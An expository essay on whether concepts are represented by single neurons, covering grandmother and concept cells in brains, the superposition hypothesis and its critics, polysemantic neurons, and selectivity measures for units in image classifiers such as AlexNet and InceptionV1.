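Gale and colleagues tested which code networks tend to learn by training small ones to sort patterns into ten classes. They varied the amount of dropout, a technique that randomly switches off some of the hidden units during training. They counted a unit as selective if its activations for one class didn't overlap with its activations for the others. Networks had an average of 18 selective units without dropout, 16 with 20% dropout, 21 with 50% and 74 with 90%. Only 90% dropout, which is more than researchers normally use, made much difference. Because there were only ten classes, many of the 74 units must have been selective for the same class as another unit.

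### Grandmother cells

Neuroscientists call the brain's version of a localist unit a "grandmother cell". The name comes from a story Jerome Lettvin told his students (retold in Zimmer, 2009). In the story, a surgeon cures a man of thoughts about his overbearing mother by removing all of his mother cells, then looks for grandmother cells.

Most neuroscientists reject the grandmother cell hypothesis, but the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers defended it in a 2009 review. In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, Bowers proposes that some neurons respond most strongly to one familiar category, such as a well-known person, an object or a word. On this hypothesis, such a neuron may respond more weakly to similar things, and the brain identifies the category when the neuron's firing passes a threshold. In the 2009 review, he also specified that the neuron doesn't directly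 help to represent anything else. By this definition, our DOG unit is a grandmother cell in the first network but not in the second.

The word "familiar" rules out some apparent counterexamples. In 2017 Chang and Tsao reported that neurons in monkeys' visual cortex track dimensions along which faces vary, and that the pattern of activity across about 200 of them identifies a face. They took this as evidence against cells for individual faces. Bowers replies that the monkeys had never met the people in the pictures and nobody expects a brain to have a dedicated cell for a stranger.

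Plaut and McClelland replied to the 2009 review mainly by distinguishing activity from knowledge. A network's knowledge is in the strengths of its connections, and its activity is what those connections produce for a given input. In the 1981 reading model, the knowledge that "time" is a word is localist, because it is in the connections of one word unit, and the model no longer recognises "time" without that unit. But a unit can respond only to "time" even if the knowledge needed to recognise the word is spread over the connections of many units, so a selective response is not evidence that the knowledge is in that unit's connections alone. *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* reports a possible example from artificial networks that process views of a virtual room. Many units were selective for place, as some neurons in rats are, but the study concluded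 that the most selective ones were not needed to work out the location. Its reviewers objected that such networks may be poor models of a rodent's brain.

Plaut and McClelland add that showing that a neuron responds to only one thing would require testing it on every possible stimulus. For example, one study found one neuron out of 850 that responded strongly to one of 27 faces, but the neuron may have responded to an unusual feature of that face that people outside the study also have.

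They also ask what counts as one thing for a cell to represent. Bowers can recognise a piece of toast at breakfast without ever having seen that piece before, so a cell for that piece can't explain the recognition. A cell for toast in general would fail to distinguish buttered toast from burnt toast. However finely a localist theory divides categories, some further distinction will matter in some context. Bowers answers that the theory needs a separate cell only for things that a person can identify. On this view, McClelland may have a cell for tulips and none for the particular tulip on the table, and other active neurons can account for how that tulip looks.

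This answer makes the theory more plausible, but it also means that a grandmother cell explains less. If other neurons encode the details of the tulip, we could learn from the tulip cell what McClelland calls the flower, but little about what he sees.

### The superposition catastrophe

Localist codes have an advantage when a network must hold several items at once. In 1986 Christoph von der Malsburg described the problem that distributed codes face, now called the superposition catastrophe. Suppose a network uses four units for four words:

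| Word | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| cot | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| fog | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Holding "cat" and "dog" together turns on all four units, and so does holding "cot" and "fog". Nothing in the activity shows which pair the network is holding. With one unit per word, every combination would look different. (Despite the name, this is a separate idea from the superposition hypothesis, which is about how a network could represent more features than it has units.)

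The problem is much less serious for sparse codes. Suppose a layer has 1,000 units and each item has five active units chosen at random. Two items together activate at most ten units, so the chance that they activate all five units of a given third item is at most C(10, 5) / C(1000, 5), or about 3 in 100 billion. The catastrophe is therefore a good argument against dense distributed codes, but it doesn't show that a network needs localist ones.

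To see what networks learn when they face this problem, Bowers and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back into themselves, to hold lists of words in short-term memory and repeat them. The networks were adapted from a model whose designers had credited its success to distributed codes. But *Using single unit recordings in PDP and localist models* (Bowers, 2017) reports that one of the 200 hidden units responded selectively to the word "cot". Networks learned more localist units when they had to hold more words at once, and those that learned one word at a time had non-selective codes. A follow-up study, *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner?* (Bowers, Vankov and colleagues, 2016), found that networks could recall lists of new words only if they had learned localist units, contrary to the usual view that distributed codes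 generalise better.

In these networks, unlike in a brain, researchers can test every item the network has learned. They measured a unit's selectivity as the smallest gap between its activation for one item and its activation for any other, and required a gap of more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the same measure, Vankov and Bowers found no localist units in simple feedforward networks that learned to link random patterns, even when several similar patterns shared an output. They found some in networks that learned to give the same output for different photographs of a person, including one network in which 16 of the 500 hidden units were selective for a face. Vankov and Bowers don't yet know why the two kinds of network differ.

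The 2009 review had said that selective units in such networks would falsify a core claim of parallel distributed processing, the approach that Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart championed. Plaut and McClelland deny that this claim is part of the approach. They say the approach lets learning determine the code, and they expect sparser codes when similar inputs need different outputs. Under their distinction between activity and knowledge, a researcher who wanted to show that the network relies on the "cot" unit to recall "cot" would have to remove the unit and check whether recall fails for that word alone.

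### Concept cells in the human brain

The best-known examples of selective neurons come from recordings in people. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) studied eight patients with epilepsy whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. The electrodes were in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and is important for memory. The researchers first showed each patient about 94 pictures. For every picture that produced a response, they later showed three to eight different pictures of the same person or thing.

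They recorded from 993 units, some of them single neurons and others small groups of neurons that they could not separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and on average each responded to only 2.8% of the pictures shown. Fifty-one units responded consistently to different pictures of the same person, building, animal or object. One neuron responded to all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself and to none of the other 80 pictures, including those of her with Brad Pitt. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name, which have no simple visual feature in common.

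Quian Quiroga and colleagues don't conclude that each neuron represents one thing. Eight of the 51 units responded to two different individuals or objects, although six of those eight were groups of neurons. The researchers also argue that if a neuron responded to only one thing, they would have been very unlikely to find that thing by showing about 90 pictures in half an hour.

Waydo and colleagues used this last argument to estimate a from recordings of 1,425 units in 34 sessions. They started by assuming that every value of a was equally likely, then used Bayes' rule to find which values best fit the number of pictures that produced responses. The average estimate was 0.54%. If an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 objects, each neuron would respond to roughly 50–150 of them. With about a billion neurons in the medial temporal lobe, each object would activate about 5 million of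 them.

Waydo and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper bound because electrodes miss neurons that stay silent and the researchers chose pictures that the patients would know well. They also make the doubtful assumption that all the neurons are equally sparse. At *a* = 0.54%, a typical session should have about 16 responsive units, but the real sessions averaged eight. Some neurons are probably much more selective than others, so a typical figure may not describe the Jennifer Aniston neuron.

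Gubian and colleagues answered in 2017 that even a localist unit can respond to many things. They recorded from a model of reading that has one unit for each of about 30,000 words. With settings that let the model identify words correctly, each unit responded above its baseline to about 50 words. For example, the unit for DOG also responded to LOG, FOG and JOG. In *Localist models in psychology*, Page similarly uses a model known to be localist to reproduce patterns that others had taken as evidence for distributed codes.

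This undermines the inference from "responds to 50–150 items" to "not a grandmother cell". Waydo and colleagues count any response above their threshold, however weak, and the threshold can be low for a quiet neuron. The Jennifer Aniston neuron produced about five spikes for her pictures, but two could be enough to count as a response. Still, Gubian and colleagues' result doesn't show that the brain is localist. It would help to know what else each neuron responds to. If the other items mostly resemble the one it responds to most, as LOG resembles DOG, the neuron looks more like a localist unit with some spillover. If they are unrelated, that explanation is much less convincing.

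Other recordings suggest much less selectivity. *Distributed representation of visual objects by single neurons* (2015) reports that 432 neurons in the human hippocampus and amygdala each encoded 26% of the objects on average during realistic viewing, almost 50 times the share that Waydo and colleagues estimate. Differences in how the studies showed objects and counted responses may explain part of this gap. For *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons* (2019), Reber, Bausch and colleagues recorded from 4,917 units in 25 patients. A classifier using the pattern of activity across many units could identify the category of pictures that weren't in its training data, so the population carries information about broad categories as well as individuals.

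### Mixed selectivity

Some neurons respond to combinations of conditions, a property neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. In 2013 Rigotti and colleagues described such neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys performing a memory task. A neuron's response could depend on both the object a monkey had seen and the task it was doing, so the object alone was not enough to predict the response.

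Hinton and colleagues give an example that shows why a network might need such units. Its vocabulary includes the words "wig" and "leg", but not "weg" or "lig". Suppose a decision unit adds up a weight for each letter and should be active only if the total exceeds a threshold θ. The two words require

w + i + g > θ and l + e + g > θ,

which together give w + i + l + e + 2g > 2θ. The two non-words require

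w + e + g ≤ θ and l + i + g ≤ θ,

which together give w + i + l + e + 2g ≤ 2θ. No weights can satisfy both. The problem disappears if the network has units for the pairs "wi" and "le".

A unit for "wi" has mixed selectivity with respect to the first and second letters, but it is easy to name. So mixed selectivity doesn't make a neuron uninterpretable. Neurons that combine several conditions in different amounts are more difficult to interpret, because there may be no short phrase that describes them.

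### Describing monkey neurons in words

Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, tried to describe individual neurons in two areas of the monkey visual system: V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and V4, a later one. They used a "digital twin", an artificial network trained to predict how each recorded neuron responds to a picture. For each neuron:

1. The twin predicts the neuron's response to 1.2 million photographs.
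2. A language model reads detailed captions of the 15 photographs with the strongest predicted responses and writes a description of what drives the neuron. For neurons with enough baseline activity, it does the same for the 15 weakest.
3. An image generator makes new pictures from the description.
4. The researchers adjust the position, size and rotation of each new picture, and the twin predicts the neuron's response.

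As a control, they made the same adjustments to random photographs. The table shows how many neurons had at least one picture that reached the target:

| Area | Target compared with natural photographs | From descriptions | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 | Top 5% of responses | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4 | Bottom 5% | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1 | Top 5% | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1 | Bottom 5% | 56.6% | 23.5% |

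The descriptions of V1 neurons mention edges, fine or coarse patterns and contrast, which matches what neuroscientists already knew. The descriptions of V4 neurons combine shape, colour and texture, as in a glossy, eye-like form. Lad and colleagues conclude that single neurons are more interpretable than many researchers have thought.

The test is less demanding than it looks from the percentages. The top 5% of 1.2 million photographs is 60,000 photographs, so a generated picture can pass while producing a much weaker response than the 15 photographs the description was based on. The test also doesn't measure responses to pictures that don't fit the description, so it can't detect a neuron that responds to several unrelated things. The digital twin predicted all the responses, and nobody showed the generated pictures to a monkey. The researchers also kept only neurons that the twin predicted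 well, which excluded 48% of the recorded neurons in V4 and 16% in V1.

Even if the descriptions are accurate, they don't make V4 localist with respect to animals or objects. A neuron for eye-like shapes may respond to a dog, an owl or a shiny button, just as the unit for "t" responds to many words. A researcher would still have to combine readings from many neurons to find out which animal or object the monkey is looking at.

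## Why a concept might or might not line up with one neuron

Training rewards a network for good outputs, not for having a unit that means "dog". If some units end up with clear meanings, something in how the network computes must make that more likely. The usual explanation is the nonlinear function applied to each unit.

### The privileged basis

Consider a layer without such a function. It computes h = Wx from its input x, and the next layer computes Vh. Let O be any rotation of the activations. If we replace W with OW and V with VOᵀ, the output becomes

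VOᵀOWx = VWx,

because Oᵀ undoes the rotation. The new network gives the same output as the old one for every input, although its units have different activations.

Suppose a layer has one unit for dogs and one for cats, so a dog produces activations (1, 0) and a cat produces (0, 1). Rotating these activations by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) for the dog and (−0.71, 0.71) for the cat, so both units now respond to both animals. If the next layer's weights reverse the rotation, the network's outputs are unchanged, so the training loss is the same whether or not each animal has its own unit.

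Now suppose the layer applies ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, to each unit separately. The original network is unaffected. In the rotated one, the cat becomes (0, 0.71), and rotating that back gives (0.5, 0.5), which is half dog and half cat. The two versions now behave differently, so training can favour one of them, which is why neurons form a privileged basis.

Training may favour the version with one unit per animal because ReLU works on one unit at a time. If "dog" has its own unit, the network can discard weak evidence for dogs without also affecting whatever else a shared unit would carry. But other pressures can outweigh this advantage. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to pass ten features through five hidden units with ReLU. For each setting, they trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest error.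 When features were active often, each unit carried one feature. As features became rarer, more units carried several, and some networks had units of both kinds.

The ReLU in the hidden layer doesn't help those networks perform their task, and training leads them to avoid its effect where possible, for example by keeping every unit positive. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained networks to compute absolute values, which requires the ReLU because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Features again tended to line up with units, but the networks could also compute absolute values for features that shared units.

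### Cat faces and car fronts

A well-known unit with several apparent meanings is number 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers built in 2014. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported in *Zoom In* that it responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They considered whether these had something in common, but the images they computed to activate the neuron strongly showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, "not some subtle shared feature".

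Language models have similar neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

Polysemantic neurons make it hard to explain a network one neuron at a time. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them could stand for any of 25 connections between those meanings.

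### Three features in two units

Olah and colleagues suggested that a network mixes features to save space. A layer with n units has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have units by giving each feature its own direction, with small overlaps between directions. These overlaps cause some interference, so each active feature looks like a slight activation of others.

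Elhage and colleagues built a toy model to show that training can produce such an arrangement. Its input x is a list of n features, each of which is zero most of the time and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The model squeezes the list into a smaller number of hidden units and then tries to recover it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Each column of W is the direction for one feature, and each entry of WᵀW is the overlap between two of these directions. Training reduces the squared difference between x′ and x, giving more weight to more important features.

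With three equally important, equally rare features and two hidden units, the best arrangement is three directions at 120 degrees:

W₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), W₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2).

Any two of them overlap by cos 120° = −1/2, so WᵀW has 1 on its diagonal and −1/2 everywhere else. Here is what happens to several inputs when b = 0:

| Input x | Hidden units h | WᵀWx | Output after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
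| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, −1/2, −1/2) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (0, 1, 0) | (−0.5, 0.87) | (−1/2, 1, −1/2) | (0, 1, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) | (1/2, 1/2, −1) | (1/2, 1/2, 0) |
| (1, 1/2, 0) | (0.75, 0.43) | (3/4, 0, −3/4) | (3/4, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The model recovers a single active feature exactly, because ReLU clips the interference of −1/2 to zero. It recovers two equally active features at half strength each. If one feature is twice as active as another, the weaker one disappears. Three equally active features cancel out.

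Both hidden units are polysemantic. The first has an activation of 1 for feature 1 and −1/2 for each of the others. The second does not respond to feature 1 but responds to features 2 and 3 with opposite signs. Since there is no ReLU on the hidden units, we can rotate them without changing the output, but no rotation will give them one meaning each. A unit has zero activation for a feature only if the feature's direction is at right angles to it. In two dimensions, at most one of the three directions can be, so every unit responds to at least two features. By contrast, rotating the dog and cat directions back gave each animal its own unit again.

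### Why rare features make overlap worthwhile

To see when the triangle is worth using despite its errors, suppose each feature is independently on (1) with probability p and off (0) otherwise. A network without superposition could give two features a unit each and always output 0 for the third. Its average squared error is p.

The triangle makes no error unless at least two features are on. The error is 1/2 when exactly two are on and 3 when all three are, so the average is

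3p²(1 − p) × 1/2 + p³ × 3 = 1.5p² + 1.5p³.

If each feature is on 1% of the time, the triangle's error is about 0.00015, compared with 0.01 for ignoring a feature. If each is on half the time, the triangle does worse, with an error of 0.56 compared with 0.5. In this simplified version, the two errors are equal when each feature is on about 46% of the time.

The same reasoning applies to larger networks. When features are rare, most inputs that contain any feature contain only one, and for those inputs negative overlaps cause no error because ReLU outputs zero. Positive overlaps still cause errors, but a slightly negative b can remove them if the overlaps are small. In a network with five features and two hidden units, for example, the directions form a pentagon in which neighbours overlap by about 0.31. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks had a negative b, which removed this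 noise, and longer directions, which compensated for the negative b. A purely linear model cannot remove interference, so it never does better by representing more features than it has dimensions.

All this assumes that a network represents a feature as a direction, and that it represents two features together by adding their directions. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) argues against taking this for granted. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steer towards their own task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated one. Hewitt searched for vectors that behave this way, and a model may rarely produce similar ones by itself. Still, they are evidence that changing a direction's strength can change its meaning.

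### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Superposition in a layer of neurons produces polysemantic neurons, but a polysemantic neuron is not proof of superposition. For example, the rotated dog and cat layer had two polysemantic units but only two features. A neuron can respond to a mixture for at least three other reasons.

One reason a concept might not line up with one neuron is that training may favour neurons that respond to more than one thing. Bricken and colleagues imagine a language model with a single neuron that is either on or off. There are four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own next token. The model's loss is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the correct token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model can predict A's token with certainty but must split its probability evenly among three tokens in the other contexts,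 for a loss of (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the neuron that responds to both.

The model in the example doesn't distinguish A from B, so this isn't superposition. Bricken and colleagues also trained real networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This makes superposition impossible, but individual neurons could still be polysemantic. We could say that the neuron in the example represents one thing, "A or B", but that label won't help a reader much if A is Korean text and B is a web request.

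A neuron can also have a single function that isn't apparent from a list of the inputs that activate it. *Computation in superposition: two handcrafted models* describes a six-neuron network that learned to recognise the names of eight famous athletes. The researchers expected each neuron to respond to several athletes, so that the combination of active neurons would identify a name. Some neurons did roughly that, but others worked in pairs to detect first and last names that don't belong together. Suppose the network scores "Babe" as +1 and "Ruth" as −1, and "Peyton" as +2 and "Manning" as −2. A correct name adds up to zero, while "Peyton Ruth" adds up to 1 and activates one neuron of the pair. The names that activate this neuron would look like a random mixture to anyone who didn't know that it detects mismatches.

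Finally, unrelated inputs may require the same output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama model that promotes the word "John" both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if we judge it by the topics of those questions rather than by the word it promotes.

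### The car and the dogs

Since mixed responses have several possible causes, the best evidence for superposition would be a circuit in which a network mixes a feature into other neurons and later separates it again. Olah and colleagues thought they had found one in InceptionV1. A neuron in one of its middle layers detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. This neuron feeds into a number of neurons in the next layer that seemed mainly to detect dogs, and that layer has no pure car neuron of its own.

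They took this as a sign that the mixing was "in some sense, deliberate". The network already had a separate car neuron, so the mixing couldn't have happened because the network failed to tell cars from dogs. They argued that a later layer can detect which one was present as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, and that mixing them leaves neurons free for more important things.

Nick Cammarata, who found the circuit with Chris Olah in 2019 and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, has since changed his mind. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he says of the supposed car signal that "nothing reads that combination". If he is right, no later neuron recovers the car from the pattern across the dog neurons, which is the step that would make the circuit an example of superposition.

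According to a Chinese press report on the essay, 高 (2026), *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, Cammarata's team traced gradients through the circuit, ablated parts of it, and concluded that those neurons instead detect symmetrical objects facing the camera. The training photographs include far more dogs than cars, so the procedure that computes an ideal image for each neuron kept producing dogs. The signal from the car neuron picks up the information "facing forwards" at this layer, then continues to later circuits for both cars and dogs.

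On this account, later car neurons do receive input from the front-facing neurons, so the disagreement is about how they use it. In a superposition circuit, a later car neuron would need weights that match the car's pattern across the layer, so that its inputs add up for cars and cancel out for dogs. If the neuron uses the layer only to detect that something is facing forwards, and gets its information about cars from elsewhere, then it isn't recovering a car feature hidden in that layer. A researcher could test this by removing only the direction for cars in the layer's activation space and checking whether later neurons stop responding to cars in general or only stop distinguishing which way the cars are facing.

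According to 高, Cammarata now thinks that the cat and car neuron detects V shapes, including the pointed face of a fox, a jet of flame and the front of a car, and that round things such as balls and wheels lower its activation. This contradicts the claim in *Zoom In* that there is no shared feature. The V-shape explanation would also have to account for the neuron's response to cat legs. The "V shape" label could be wrong like the old one, and plain drawings of Vs would be a good way to test it, similar to how Olah and colleagues used drawings of curves to test their labels for curve detectors.

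The car circuit was the only one of its kind that Cammarata ever saw, and he says he knows of no other published example. This is a serious gap in the evidence for a hypothesis that changed how the field works. But because the hypothesis led many researchers to train sparse autoencoders instead of tracing circuits between neurons, few people have been looking for another example.

### Recursive generalization

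Cammarata offers an alternative explanation for most polysemantic neurons, which he calls recursive generalization. A neuron starts by detecting one thing, then comes to detect related things, and then things related to those. His example is a neuron in a language model that first responded to "iy", then also to "diy", and then to "do it yourself". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would find no connection. 高 describes another example, in which a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers eventually responds to broccoli.

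The two hypotheses make different predictions:

| | Superposition | Recursive generalization |
|---|---|---|
| Things that share a neuron | May be unrelated, especially if they rarely occur together | Are linked by a chain of related things |
| New responses during training | Can appear without any link to the old ones | Extend something the neuron already detects |
| Later layers | Separate the features by combining many neurons | Use the neuron's broad response as it is |
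| A layer with fewer neurons | Packs more unrelated features into each neuron | Has neurons for broader categories |

The record of training is more informative than the finished neuron, because someone who looks hard enough can find a chain of associations between almost any two things. The annotators who looked at random sets of sentences from BERT found a pattern in 14% of them, even though they could not invent intermediate steps. A stricter test would have someone predict, from an early stage of training, what else a neuron will come to detect, and then check those predictions against the trained neuron. The same person should also make predictions for a neuron with shuffled responses, to show how often guesses are right by chance.

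Cammarata ran a version of the test in the table's last row. He reportedly cut layer 3b of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable, and each covered more. For example, one detector of curves and rings replaced ten detectors of curves at particular angles. This counts against the idea that a network short of neurons will always start mixing unrelated things. However, the toy model predicts superposition only for rare features, and curves are common in photographs. A similar cut to a late layer, where features such as particular dog breeds are much rarer, would be a harder test of whether neurons can cover more and stay interpretable.

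The toy model also predicts less arbitrary mixtures than Cammarata suggests when he writes that we would learn "almost nothing" from a neuron's groupings. Elhage and colleagues found that features that occur together tend to have perpendicular directions when there is room. With less room, their directions move close together, and with too little, the model represents their combination as one feature. Features that never occur together tend to have opposing directions. So a neuron that covers several related things doesn't by itself rule out superposition.

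It is also hard to tell from sparse autoencoder results whether a neuron mixes several features or detects one feature that spans several human categories. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that autoencoders can split some of the network's polysemantic neurons into purer features, as we would expect if the features were in superposition. But an autoencoder could also split a real V-shape detector into one feature for cat faces and another for car fronts, because the two kinds of image activate the rest of the layer differently. To show that the network uses this distinction, a researcher would need to find later neurons that respond differently to the two features.

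Both hypotheses can be true of the same neuron. The order in which a neuron acquired its responses does not determine how later layers use them. The "iy" neuron may have developed as Cammarata describes, and later layers may still combine it with hundreds of others to tell "diy" from other words with the same sound. Whether that would also count as superposition depends on whether the layer has more features than neurons, which depends on how we count features.

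### What remains of superposition

Cammarata's argument is about neurons. It doesn't affect the mathematics of the toy model, and superposition could still occur in the residual stream. Overlap is to be expected there because GPT-2's 36,864 neurons all write to a stream with only 768 entries, so at most 768 of their value vectors can be at right angles to one another. A later neuron that reads one of these vectors will usually pick up traces of others.

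*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* gives an example from a trained transformer with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a stream of 256 entries. One path in the model runs from the current token to the scores for the next token without passing through any neurons. For the token "IN", the largest weight on this path raises the score of "utions". "INutions" never occurs in the training text, so this weight can only make predictions worse. The researchers attribute it to compression, because the connections between all the tokens share the same 256 numbers and the model can't adjust each connection independently. The model still predicts well because other paths usually outweigh the error.

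Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues for a similar division, with something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Linsefors argues that compression is more necessary in the stream, that superposition everywhere would cause too much noise, and that correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile. Another reason is that VPD, a method for splitting a model's parameters into components, found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons. That count may be wrong, because VPD could miss components or merge them.

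Some theoretical results suggest that neurons could still benefit from superposition. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, distinguish storing features in overlapping directions from computing with them in that form. They construct a one-layer MLP that works out, for every pair of features, whether both are present. With 100 features there are 4,950 pairs, and the MLP uses superposition instead of one neuron per pair. The construction doesn't show that training produces such networks. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* casts doubt on an apparent example in a trained toy model, which seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. It traces the model's advantage to an unintended mixing of the inputs in the training targets, and the advantage vanished when the researchers removed the mixing.

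Cammarata also doesn't claim that every neuron has a single meaning. He supports his hypothesis with a retrained image network and audits of language models. But *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper he co-wrote, accepts that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic". For those neurons, superposition remains a possible explanation, along with the vague neurons that Bricken and colleagues describe.

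## Evidence from image networks

Researchers were arguing about single units in image classifiers long before anyone could examine the internals of a large language model. Most of their experiments are now of historical interest, because the networks generally date from 2012 to 2015 and current vision models are larger and have a different design. But the present dispute about neurons grew out of this work, and one of the newest results comes from retraining InceptionV1.

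### Random directions and rotated layers

A common way to interpret a unit was to find the pictures that activated it most and describe what they shared. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2014), Christian Szegedy and colleagues tried this on both single units and random directions, which are random weightings of all the units in a layer. The top pictures for the random directions also seemed to share something, such as dogs with brown heads. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that single units are no better than random directions for finding out what a layer represents.

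They judged the pictures by eye, and people find patterns easily, as the annotators did with random directions in BERT. A single unit can also make a random direction look meaningful. Suppose a layer has 256 units. One is near zero for most pictures but reaches 50 for buses, and the others each vary by about 1 from picture to picture. A random direction of length 1 gives each unit a weight of around 1/16, positive or negative. If the bus unit's weight is positive, a bus adds about 50/16, or 3, to the direction's value, while the other units together make it vary by only about 1. The top pictures will therefore be mostly buses, and the direction will look like a bus detector because of that one unit.

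In 2017 Bau and colleagues tested the claim with a score rather than by visual inspection. They took a layer of 256 units from an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes and applied a random rotation to its activations. Since the next layer's weights can undo a rotation, the rotated version is exactly as accurate as the original. They applied the rotation gradually, and at each step they used Network Dissection to count how many different concepts had a matching unit. Network Dissection finds matches by comparing the area where a unit is active with regions that people have marked.

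The count fell as the rotation increased, and after a full rotation most of the matches were gone. So in this layer the original units matched human concepts much better than random mixtures of those units did, although the network could have worked equally well with either. We would expect this if the nonlinear function applied to each unit makes training more likely to line features up with units.

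However, random mixtures are a weak baseline, and nobody proposes explaining a network with them. The experiment did not test directions that a researcher or a second network has searched for. The matches were also loose, because Network Dissection sets a low threshold for counting a match.

### Two measures of selectivity

A unit can match a concept better than a random direction does and still be a poor indicator of it. Researchers assess this by measuring the unit's selectivity, or how much more strongly it responds to one class of pictures than to the others. Two measures of selectivity were popular, and they often disagree.

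The class-conditional mean measure, which Ari Morcos and colleagues used in 2018, compares averages:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average over pictures from all the other classes. If activations can't be negative, the result lies between 0 and 1.

Precision is measured only on a unit's strongest activations. In a 2015 study, Bolei Zhou and colleagues took the 60 pictures that activated a unit most and asked people to label what drove the activation. If 50 of the 60 showed lamps, the unit's precision was 50/60, or 0.83. They called a unit an object detector if its precision was above 0.75.

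A unit can do very well on averages and very badly on precision. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 classes with 1,000 pictures each, and a unit responds like this:

| Pictures | Number | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Buses | 1,000 | 10 |
| Ten pictures from each of the other 999 classes | 9,990 | 50 |
| Everything else | 989,010 | 0 |

The average activation is 10 for buses and 9,990 × 50 / 999,000 = 0.5 for the rest, so the selectivity is 9.5 / 10.5, or about 0.9. But the 60 strongest activations all come from the 9,990 pictures in the middle row, none of which shows a bus. No class has more than ten pictures in that row, so no class can have a precision above 10/60, or 0.17. Lowering the threshold doesn't make the label accurate either. Counting every activation of 10 or more includes all the buses, but they make up only 9% of the total.

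The score is high because μ_rest is an average over 999 classes, which is small for a unit that is usually inactive. Any class with a moderately higher average then produces a score near 1. Precision has the opposite weakness because it ignores everything below the top 60 images, so a unit that responds to 60 buses and misses the other 940 gets a perfect score.

### Looking for an object detector

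In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) applied these measures and several others to 5,210 units from the last three hidden layers of AlexNet. They used the 721,536 training pictures that the network classified correctly. In one layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units examined scored above 0.9 on the class-conditional mean measure, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9.

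Even units that scored well on both precision and mean selectivity were less impressive when the researchers looked at all their activations. One unit had a precision of 0.98 for Monarch butterflies and a mean selectivity of 0.92, so it was a Monarch detector by the 2015 criterion. But the precision score covered only the 60 images that activated the unit most, 59 of which were Monarchs. The dataset contained 1,241 Monarchs, and 72 of them didn't activate the unit at all.

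A stricter test measures the share of a class's pictures that activate a unit more strongly than any picture from another class does. A grandmother cell of the kind Bowers found in small recurrent networks would score 1. The highest score in AlexNet was 0.08, also for Monarchs.

Gale and colleagues also looked for the threshold that gives the best balance between catching a class and rejecting the rest. They measured the balance with informedness:

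informedness = share of the class above the threshold + share of other pictures below it − 1.

The best unit scored 0.91, once again for Monarchs. Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the pictures above its threshold were nevertheless of other things. (Their other figures imply about 98% at most, which makes little difference.)

The low precision comes mostly from the rarity of Monarchs. A unit that responds to every Monarch and to 9% of other pictures has an informedness of 0.91, yet it gets 1,241 hits and about 65,000 false alarms. Screening tests for rare diseases have the same problem, but they can still be useful if a doctor follows up a positive result with other tests. A network can do something similar by combining units. With so many false alarms, nobody could identify Monarchs from this unit alone, but it still carries a lot of information about them.

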